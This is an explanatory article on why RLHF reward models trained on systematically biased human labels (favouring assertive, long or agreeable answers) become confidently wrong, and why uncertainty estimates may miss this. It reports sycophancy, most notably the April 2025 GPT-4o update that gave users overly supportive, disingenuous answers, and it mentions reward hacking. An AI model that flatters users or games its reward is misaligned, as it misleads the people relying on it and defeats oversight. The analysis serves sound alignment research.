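# Confidently wrong reward models: can uncertainty estimates detect systematic bias in human labels?

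## What a reward model learns, and what its uncertainty is meant to tell you

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer a score that stands in for its quality. Developers train it on comparisons between answers made by human raters, then use its scores to train a language model such as a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer.

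Suppose a user asks whether rice left on the kitchen counter overnight is safe to eat after reheating. Answer A is that it probably isn't, because some bacteria in rice survive cooking and can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy, though the risk depends on how warm the kitchen was. Answer B is that the rice is perfectly safe, since heating it until it steams kills everything harmful. A is right and B is wrong, but B is shorter, firmer and more pleasant to read, and nine out of ten raters pick it. A reward model trained on many such choices will score B above A and predict that raters will prefer B with a probability of about 90%. That figure is a good forecast of the raters' choices but a bad guide to whether the rice is safe.

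B's assertive tone is a cue, a feature that raters reward even though it doesn't make an answer better. Length and agreement with the user can also be cues. A and B form a conflict pair because the worse answer, B, has more of the cue. If the reward model scores B higher and its uncertainty estimate doesn't flag this preference, the model has made a confident error.

### From comparisons to a score

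*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, describes how the comparisons were collected. The developers used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set produced far more comparisons than prompts. The contractors mostly ranked answers to prompts that other people had written, and had to guess what those people wanted. The developers told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A label therefore records which answer somebody picked, given particular instructions and what that person knew.

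To turn picks into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference between the two scores is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 4.1 therefore means nothing without another answer's score to compare it with.

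The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number where the original would have output the next word. Training adjusts its parameters to make the raters' observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training minimises the average over all comparisons. A model that gave the chosen answer a 90% chance incurs a loss of about 0.1 on that comparison. One that gave it 10% incurs about 2.3. So the heaviest correction falls where the model leaned firmly against the raters.

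In the rice example, nine votes in ten go to B, so the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of B is 90%, which corresponds to a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, in B's favour. The model is trained to match the vote share, and nothing in the loss refers to the toxin. In practice a reward model seldom gets ten votes on one pair. It usually gets a few votes on each of many thousands of pairs, and because all of them share the same parameters, it fits patterns that hold across them. One such pattern is that the firmer answer tends to win, which is easy to pick up from text.

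### What the score is for

Developers then optimise against the score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is

maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the new model's output has drifted from the starting model's. A larger β keeps the two closer together, which limits how much the algorithm can increase the reward.

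Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, while a related technique, rejection sampling, fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring answers. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which matters for conflict pairs. If A and B are the candidates, the user gets B whether it scores 2.2 higher than A or only 0.1 higher.

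Training recipes have become more elaborate since InstructGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of post-training, and much of the reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. Reward models trained on preferences are still used too. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ends with a stage that mixes checkable problems with preference-based rewards. A program can't check advice about leftover rice, so training on questions like that still depends on raters' comparisons.

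### Noise in the labels, and bias in the labels

Random label noise is error unrelated to what the answers contain, such as when a rater clicks the wrong button or loses concentration at the end of a shift. Systematic label bias is error that goes in the same direction whenever a given feature is present. If a kitchen scale has a trembling needle, averaging ten readings largely cancels the error. If the scale is set 200 grams too high, all ten readings will be wrong even though they agree, and averaging them won't help.

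Random noise and systematic bias affect the reward margin differently. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) models random noise by swapping the chosen and rejected answers with a fixed probability. If careful raters would prefer A to B 80% of the time and one label in five is swapped, the recorded share for A falls to 68% and the fitted margin shrinks from about 1.4 to about 0.75, still in A's favour. As long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped, this kind of noise makes the reward model less confident but doesn't reverse its ranking. A systematic bias can shift the share from 80% for A to 90% for B, and the model then confidently ranks B above A.

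Averaging doesn't remove smaller biases either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a condition that affects a fraction f of the labels and shifts the preference by δ wherever it applies, so the overall shift is f × δ. If a fifth of the labels lean by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference moves by three points, and collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce that shift. For two equally good answers, the shift from 50% to 53% becomes a reward margin of about 0.12. Their concern is raters working under psychological strain, which they present as a hypothesis, without evidence yet that it has distorted any real dataset. But the same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, such as a preference for confident prose.

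### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcomes themselves and remains however many outcomes one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more or better information can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

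Suppose a reader looks up a word that means "head", but the dictionary has a misprint and gives "tail". The reader's epistemic uncertainty still disappears, because it reflects only how far the available information narrows down the answer. Checking a second copy from the same print run would make the reader even surer. Similarly, more labels from raters who share a bias would make a reward model more confident in the biased answer.

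For preference labels the split works as follows. Let Y be 1 if a rater picks B and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the reward model's parameters, of which many settings may fit the training data about equally well. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that come with uncertainty estimates, gives the standard decomposition:

Var(Y) = Var over θ of E[Y | θ] + average over θ of Var(Y | θ).

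The term before the plus sign is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the plausible settings differ in their predictions. The other term is aleatoric uncertainty, which measures how much raters would still disagree if the right setting were known. If every plausible setting predicts 90% for B, the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If half of the settings predict 90% and half predict 10%, the aleatoric term is still 0.09 but the epistemic term rises to 0.16. To estimate the spread over θ, developers either train several reward models (an ensemble) and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, or use Bayesian methods to put a probability distribution over the parameters of a single model.

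That equation has no term for whether B is true. When one rater in ten dissents, the split is less lopsided than when all ten agree, but the labels and variances are the same whether the dissenter or the other nine are right.

The literature uses "uncertainty" for several quantities, so it helps to check which one is meant. Some developers use the reward margin itself, treating a small margin as a close call. Others train the reward model to output a spread along with each score. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, interprets that spread as ambiguity in the human data, which makes it aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic estimates are a third kind. All three can look reassuring at once on the rice pair.

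### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels

Someone who asks whether a reward model is uncertain about an answer may want to know whether the training data contained anything like it, or whether the labels in that data were right. The first question is about novelty, the distance between an input and the training data, and the second is about bias.

An epistemic estimate is meant to rise when an input is unlike the training data. If that data covers everyday cooking, many parameter settings will give similar predictions about everyday dishes but different ones about fermenting breadfruit in a pit, so the estimate for the breadfruit question ought to be high. The rice question is surrounded by thousands of training comparisons. The cue favoured the same side in most of them, so all plausible parameter settings have learned the same pattern and the estimate should stay low.

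Novelty and bias can also occur together. The breadfruit answers may differ in assertiveness, and the reward model may favor the more assertive one, as it does on other subjects. If the uncertainty estimate is high, a reader could conclude that it detected the bias, when it reflects only the unfamiliarity of the subject.

Common terminology hides this distinction. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) aims to combine two sources of doubt that earlier methods treated separately: the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar situations and inconsistency among annotators. A bias that raters share on familiar material fits neither category. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) lists both bias and the shift between training data and new inputs as sources of epistemic uncertainty, but it defines bias as the model's systematic deviation from the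 process that generated the labels, which it takes as the ground truth. If that process is a crowd of raters who favor firm answers, a model could have no bias in this sense and still prefer a firm answer that is wrong.

The scoring of uncertainty estimates has the same gap. *RewardUQ* sorts predictions into four groups, by whether they are confident and whether they are true. It counts a prediction as confident when the score intervals of the two answers do not overlap, and as true when the higher score goes to the answer that the evaluation set labels as preferred. If those labels come from raters with the same bias, the reward model's prediction about the rice counts as confident and true, which improves the model's grade.

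### Why anyone wants the uncertainty

Developers want an uncertainty estimate chiefly because training pushes a language model towards any kind of answer that the reward model scores too highly, and many such answers lie where the reward model had little data. The remedy is to lower uncertain rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) describes the common rules, which are to take the lowest score that any member of an ensemble gives, or to take the average score minus a multiple λ of the variance. It shows that both follow from one principle, in which an imagined adversary may shift the reward distribution towards low values but incurs a penalty for doing so. For the rice pair, where B leads by 2.2, the variance rule reverses the order only if λ times the difference between B's variance and A's exceeds 2.2. If the ensemble members agree about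 B as closely as they do about A, the rule subtracts the same amount from both scores and B keeps its lead.

Developers also use uncertainty to decide what to label next. Because labels are expensive, they send raters the pairs on which the current model is least certain, a strategy known as active learning. This saves money when the problem is a lack of data. But a pair on which the model is confidently wrong is unlikely to be selected, and even if it were, the same raters would probably label it the same way again.

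The last use of uncertainty is to decide when to ask for human help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a system can refuse or postpone a decision. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to preferences, recommending that the system act conservatively or ask for human review when the variance of the reward is large. In its example, a model proposes a new route for network traffic, but its estimate of whether the operator would approve is uncertain, so it should explain the trade-off and wait for confirmation. In the rice example, a food microbiologist could do the review in about a minute, but the system would request it only if the variance were large.

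All of these uses depend on the uncertainty estimate being high where the reward model is wrong, and there is no obvious reason why it would be high when the error comes from a bias that the raters share. The first question is therefore whether a reward model's uncertainty rises on the answers that biased labels have taught it to misjudge, apart from any effect of unfamiliar inputs. If it does not, the second question is how else a developer could find out that the model's confidence is misplaced.

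## What experts find when they recheck human ratings

To test whether a reward model's uncertainty rises where biased labels have misled it, researchers first need to know which labels are biased, in which direction and by how much. They can't learn this from the votes alone, as the rice example showed. One remedy is expert relabelling, in which people with more knowledge, time or tools than the original raters judge the same items again.

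### What agreement among raters can show

Developers often check their labels by measuring how much raters agree. They give the same items to several people and compute a score such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Careless clicks lower the score, so it is a reasonable test for random label noise. But a shared bias raises it, because raters who all trust a firm tone will all pick the firmer answer.

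Filtering labels by agreement has the same weakness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public set of about 40,000 human comparisons, attributes the high agreement among its raters partly to strict recruitment and partly to removing outlying labels and samples with high disagreement. Such a filter would probably keep the rice pair, since nine votes to one is not much disagreement, and it might delete the one correct vote as an outlier.

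Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, checked their crowdworkers in the usual ways before testing them for bias. In the first experiment, the workers read 900 texts, most of them by language models, and marked ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusal and factual mistakes. They passed more than 97% of the attention checks. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which the authors call good. But this figure is Gwet's AC1, which runs high when raters flag few items. By its formula, two raters who each flagged 15% of texts at random would score about 0.66, because they would mostly agree that nothing was wrong. In a second experiment, the authors also looked for errors themselves and found far more factual mistakes than the crowd had.

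### Assertive answers and missed errors

The second experiment tested whether tone affects what raters notice. Five language models of the time summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some prompts included an extra instruction that the raters couldn't see. It was either to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, to respond with authority, as if very familiar with it, to use very simple language, or to use technical language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the outputs were.

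A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model really makes. To allow for that, Hosking and colleagues carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used the results to estimate the true rate. The table gives the share of outputs in which the crowd found a factual error and the share in which the authors did.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd | Authors |
|---|---|---|
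| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

These rates leave out refusals, which the authors thought were too hard for annotators to interpret. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of outputs. The authors report that including them did not significantly change their conclusions.

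The crowd found fewer errors than the authors in every row, and the proportion it missed depended on tone. For every ten factual errors implied by the authors' rates, the crowd reported about six in the cautious outputs, two in the baseline outputs and one in the assertive ones. The crowd ranked the three groups by accuracy in the opposite order from the authors, with the assertive outputs first instead of last. This is systematic label bias in favour of an assertive tone, whereas missing the same proportion of errors everywhere would have undervalued accuracy without favouring any style. Complexity had no comparable effect. The crowd missed most of the errors in both the simple and the complex outputs, and reported nearly the same error rate for each.

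Hosking and colleagues' own error ratings come from small samples. They rated 300 examples across five conditions, which leaves at most about 60 for each, and the percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Samples of that size can't establish that assertive outputs contain more errors, and Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious ones tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. However, the crowd's undercount on assertive outputs is far too large to be chance. It is 22 points, compared with about 5 on cautious outputs. On a rough calculation that treats the outputs as independent, the difference between these undercounts is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but a larger sample would help confirm it. Hosking and colleagues also knew which effect they were looking for, and they describe their own ratings as "not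 strictly an unbiased set".

Lack of knowledge explains only part of what the crowd missed. Anyone can see whether a text repeats itself, yet the crowd reported repetition in 1.2% of the assertive outputs, while the authors found it in 10.5%. An attention check in the first experiment hints at the cause. The researchers sometimes showed workers an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression early, which then influences their answers to more specific questions.

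A reward model learns from preferences, so the bias affects it only if it influences people's preferences as well as their error marks. There is some evidence that it does, since ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores (1 would be a perfect match), even though different people supplied the two. The direction of influence is unclear, because a good answer may also sound more assured. In the first experiment, a factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal did.

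In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), domain experts tested systems that answer questions about scholarly papers, and most preferred an admission of limits to an attempt that might be unreliable. The finding is qualitative, and an honest "I don't have enough information" is not the same as refusing a reasonable request. Still, the result suggests that experts would often disagree with a crowd that chose a firm guess over a cautious reply.

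### Long answers with planted errors

Length is easier to test because experimenters can plant errors and therefore know in advance which answer is worse. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long. Some were correct, some had minor factual errors such as invented names or wrong numbers, some had major ones such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day for stress, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. The study had 377 crowd workers compare 5,280 pairs and 20 experts compare a sample of 200.

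Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead in Elo points predicts a win rate, as a reward margin does, but on a different scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate, counting a tie as half a win. In one pair, length and correctness conflict, because a long answer with several major errors is compared with a short correct one. The crowd's votes gave the long wrong answer a rating of 1025 and the short correct one 970, which predicts that the wrong answer wins 58% of the time. The experts' votes gave them 892 and 1029, which predicts that the correct answer wins 69% of the time.

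The crowd did notice gross errors. Based on its ratings, when both answers were long, the correct one had a 59% chance of beating the one with major errors, compared with 83% based on the experts' ratings. But with the crowd, major errors lowered an answer's score less than being fifty words shorter did. Asking about accuracy directly didn't help much. Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and on accuracy the crowd scored short answers with several major errors almost the same as short correct answers (955 and 963).

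The experts also preferred longer answers overall, though less than any other group of judges in the study, which included two language models. Preferring a long correct answer to a short correct one need not be a mistake, because the extra detail may be useful. But the experts also rated a long answer with one minor error at 1137, well above the short correct answer at 1029, and they rated a long answer with about three minor errors at 1024, about the same as the short correct answer. When asked only about helpfulness, they favoured long correct answers over short correct ones more strongly than the crowd did, with a predicted win rate of 79%, compared with 59% for the crowd.

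The experts also had no special knowledge of the questions. Each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and spent about two minutes on a comparison. They tended to favour whichever answer came second. Their agreement with the crowd was hardly better than chance (kappa 0.08), as was their agreement with GPT-4 (0.09). Averages over many such comparisons carry some information, but one expert's verdict on a pair is weak evidence that the crowd was wrong about it.

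Newer work also finds that length affects ratings. Over three rounds of evaluation in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible, and the density kept them from noticing factual errors. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

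### Agreement with the user

Flattery is harder to identify because agreeing with a user is often right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted the workers' choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the features that best predicted which response workers preferred. But each feature's effect was small, shifting the probability that a response was chosen by no more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response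 more likely to be chosen.

Nobody with better knowledge rechecked those labels, so the regression can show that the workers tended to reward agreement, but not how often the agreement was a mistake. In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues also ran a test where the right answer was known. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. For each, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that convincingly confirmed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so neither response flattered them. The test therefore measured how often a well-written falsehood persuades a third party, and doesn't show how the users themselves would have voted.

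Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since repeated the search for this bias with a better definition. *From Preference Data to Personalization* separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that call for correction. The language model that graded the responses matched the majority of human labels on about 92% of 299 test items, and the verdict of five experts on about 93% of another 99. The researchers then counted how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

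Much of this margin in favour of the more agreeable response came from justified agreement. On valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Agreement with invalid claims matters more for label bias, and here the datasets differ. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, the more agreeable response was favoured by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but disfavoured by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. These results support a narrower version of the 2023 finding, that some groups of raters reward unwarranted agreement on some subjects. A developer therefore can't assume that a new dataset has this bias, or that it doesn't.

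Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that even good labels can mislead a model. If a dataset contains many valid claims, raters will correctly reward responses that agree with them, but a model may still learn that agreement itself earns reward. Expert relabelling would not change those labels, because they are correct.

Warmth is a related cue. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers rated empathy more generously than experts did. Agreement between the two groups, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 depending on the aspect judged, with a median of 0.33. The researchers think the workers may have judged the apparent intention behind a message instead of what it expressed. The workers' ratings were too high on the whole, rather than scattered around the experts' ratings, which suggests a shared bias.

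### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery involved ChatGPT users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much attention to short-term feedback.

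According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

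This episode is limited evidence of label bias. The testers did not rejudge the conversations that users had rated, so there is no overturn rate. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the clicks contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the existing evidence that preference training increases sycophancy as mostly observational. OpenAI's experts did not diagnose the problem either. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and the company had no evaluation for it before deployment. The episode does show that users' approval and experts' impressions can diverge in a product with 500 million weekly users, and that the approval can look like the stronger evidence because it comes with numbers.

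### How often experts overturn the crowd

The models in the 2023 experiments are long obsolete, and the researchers built many of the answers to expose a particular cue, so ordinary preference labels need to be checked separately. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers gave the same label as each other, and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers' label still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a separate label, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. A filter for agreement among crowdworkers would have kept all of these pairs.

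Jha ranked the six language models in the dataset by the crowd's labels and then by the experts', and the two rankings were identical. The averages hid the disagreement between the two groups, so a developer who compared only the rankings could miss it. Reward models train on the individual labels, and Jha conjectures, but has not tested, that they inherit the disagreement.

The 9.2% rate at which experts reversed the crowd is not the crowd's error rate, because experts also disagree with each other. Two experts who judged the same pair in MultiPref gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Jha also examined MT-Bench, where the benchmark's creators and recruited experts judged some of the same pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 pairs where each group agreed internally. The tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but it seems two well-qualified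 groups can reverse each other about as often as experts reverse a crowd.

A reversal rate also doesn't show whether experts differ from the crowd in a consistent direction. Jha does not sort the reversals by length, tone or agreement with the user, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2023 results on assertiveness. The reversals could be noise if experts rejected the longer answer about as often as the shorter one, but if they nearly always rejected the longer one, the crowd would have a length bias relative to the experts. Wu and Aji come closer to reporting an overturn rate for a single cue, but they have only 200 expert comparisons spread over twelve kinds of answer.

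Developers also cannot safely hand the rechecking to a language model. Jha found that three language models, used as judges, all agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge with that tendency would leave some of the crowd's mistakes in place. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 paid workers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants. The researchers inspected cases where the workers disagreed with a different language model acting as judge, and tended to side with the model. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. But this check was informal, and the researchers had designed the judge's task themselves.

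### When the experts are wrong too

Experts are a better reference than a crowd only if they know something relevant that the crowd doesn't. A master's degree alone doesn't qualify someone to judge an answer about toxins in rice, and a food microbiologist has no special authority on contract law. Some comparisons also have no factual answer. A microbiologist who overturns the vote on the rice corrects a mistake, but if a professional writer overturns a vote on which of two condolence letters is better, one taste may simply have replaced another. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as part of what researchers need to understand, and not only as a data-cleaning problem.

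A bias that experts share with the raters is more troublesome than open disagreement, because their agreement hides it, just as agreement among the raters did. If both prefer the longer of two answers, the experts will confirm the crowd's label, and the developer will count the pair as verified. Wu and Aji could detect their experts' preference for longer answers only because they had planted the errors themselves, so they already knew which answers were right.

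## How a consistent rating bias becomes a confident reward

The training loss determines what a reward model learns from raters who all lean the same way. Write q(A) for the quality of answer A, measured so that unbiased judges would pick B over A with probability sigmoid(q(B) − q(A)). Write c(A) for how much of the cue A has, and b for the strength of the raters' bias. If raters respond to both quality and the cue, then

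P(rater picks B) = sigmoid(q(B) − q(A) + b × [c(B) − c(A)]).

The raters are unbiased when b = 0, and when b = 1 an extra unit of assertiveness wins a response as many votes as an extra unit of quality.

As in the rice example, the loss on a pair is lowest when the prediction matches the vote share. Shapira and colleagues show why by splitting the loss into the entropy of the votes, which training can't change, and the KL divergence between the votes and the prediction, which is zero only when the two match. Since the model predicts sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)), the loss is lowest when the reward margin equals the whole expression inside the raters' sigmoid. One score achieves this on every pair at once:

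r = q + b × c,

give or take a constant. Nothing has gone wrong in training here. A reward model that scored answers by quality alone would predict the votes less well and incur a higher loss.

Unbiased raters would produce the same votes as biased ones if assertive answers really were better, with each unit of assertiveness adding b to an answer's quality. A reward model trained on either set of votes would learn the same scores with the same uncertainty. A developer could add a separate parameter for rater bias, but the votes would determine only the sum of the bias and the real value of assertiveness. If the sum is 1, assertiveness might be worth 1 and the bias 0, or the reverse. Uncertainty about the split would remain however many votes were collected, until someone supplied outside information such as an expert relabelling. An ordinary reward model has no separate bias parameter, so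 its score includes the whole sum.

### A worked conflict pair

Suppose a gardener asks whether to cut an overgrown lavender back to bare wood. The careful answer is that old lavender wood often fails to regrow, so it's safer to leave some green shoots. The firm answer is that a hard cut always brings the plant back stronger. The firm answer is 0.5 worse and 1.5 units more assertive, and b = 1.

Unbiased judges would pick the firm answer with probability sigmoid(−0.5), or 38%, but the raters pick it with probability sigmoid(−0.5 + 1.5), or 73%. The reward model therefore learns a margin of 1.0 in favour of the firm answer, when the correct margin is −0.5. The error is 1.5, which is b times the difference in assertiveness.

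The model estimates its margin from a limited number of votes, so the estimate has a standard error, its typical distance from the value that unlimited votes would give. For n independent votes, with a share p going to the firm answer, the standard error is roughly 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)). The table shows how it shrinks as votes accumulate. The range extends two standard errors either side of 1.0, and a statistician would normally expect it to contain the right value about 95% of the time.

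| Votes | Standard error | Range for the margin | Distance from the right margin, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.10 to 1.90 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 67 |

The correct margin of −0.5 lies outside every range. The error stays at 1.5 while the standard error shrinks, so with 100 times as many votes, the estimate goes from about 7 standard errors off to about 67. Raters seldom vote thousands of times on one pair, but votes on many pairs that compare a firm wrong answer with a careful correct one have a similar effect, because the reward model uses the same parameters to score all of them.

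Random label noise has a different effect from bias. Suppose unbiased judges label the lavender pair and a software fault swaps 25% of their labels. The recorded share for the firm answer rises from 38% to 44%, and the margin shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.25, which still favours the careful answer. With 100 votes, this margin is only 1.2 standard errors below zero, so the estimate leaves doubt about which answer is better. With 10,000 votes, it is 12 standard errors below zero, and the estimate correctly favours the careful answer with little doubt. If the same fault affected the biased raters' labels, their share for the firm answer would fall from 73% to 62%, and the margin would shrink to 0.47 but still favour the wrong answer.

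A bias of b = 1 is strong, and researchers have mostly found smaller effects in ordinary preference data. A smaller bias needs more votes to become a confident error. If two answers are equally good and the bias moves the vote from 50% to 56%, the false margin is 0.24, which exceeds two standard errors after about 280 votes. A shift to 53% takes about 1,100 votes. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons, so even a slight bias can look well established if enough of them compare answers that differ in the cue.

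### Where a Bayesian reward model ends up

A Bayesian reward model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters, and updates it with each label to get a posterior. Ideally, the posterior narrows around the truth as labels accumulate. Statisticians have long studied what happens when the model is wrong, meaning that none of its parameter settings matches the process that generated the data.

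Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values, which he called the asymptotic carrier. The set depends on the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the data. It may contain several points, and the posterior need not converge within it. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point.

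*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) describes the shape of the posterior as the number of observations, n, grows. The posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. That estimate approaches θ*, the parameter setting whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that generated the data. The posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in the lavender table.

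Their theorem's requirements are simplest for independent observations drawn from one process. The model must have a fixed, finite number of parameters, and one setting, θ*, must be closer to the data than all others. Around θ*, the log-likelihood must vary smoothly and the divergence must curve upwards in every direction. The prior density must be continuous and positive at θ*. There must also be statistical tests that, given enough data, can distinguish θ* from any setting more than a given distance away. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that such tests exist when the parameter range is closed and bounded and the model varies continuously enough over it.

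The "true distribution" in these theorems is whatever process generated the data, which for a reward model is the raters' voting. The posterior therefore concentrates on the setting that best describes how people vote about lavender. The plant's ability to regrow affects the result only through the votes.

By this standard, the reward model in the lavender example is correct, because the score q + b × c reproduces the votes exactly. The ordinary theorem for correct models therefore applies, and the posterior concentrates on that score. The mistake is to treat the score as a measure of quality. The work on wrong models extends the conclusion to the more realistic case where no single score can reproduce everything raters do.

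How well the theorems apply depends on the reward model's form. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave, so it has no separate local peaks. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves similar results for such models with fewer smoothness conditions. A neural network, however, does not meet the requirement for a unique closest parameter setting, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the scores.

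If the network can match the votes exactly, all the closest settings do, so they give the same margin to the lavender pair and others like it. They can still differ on pairs unlike the training data.

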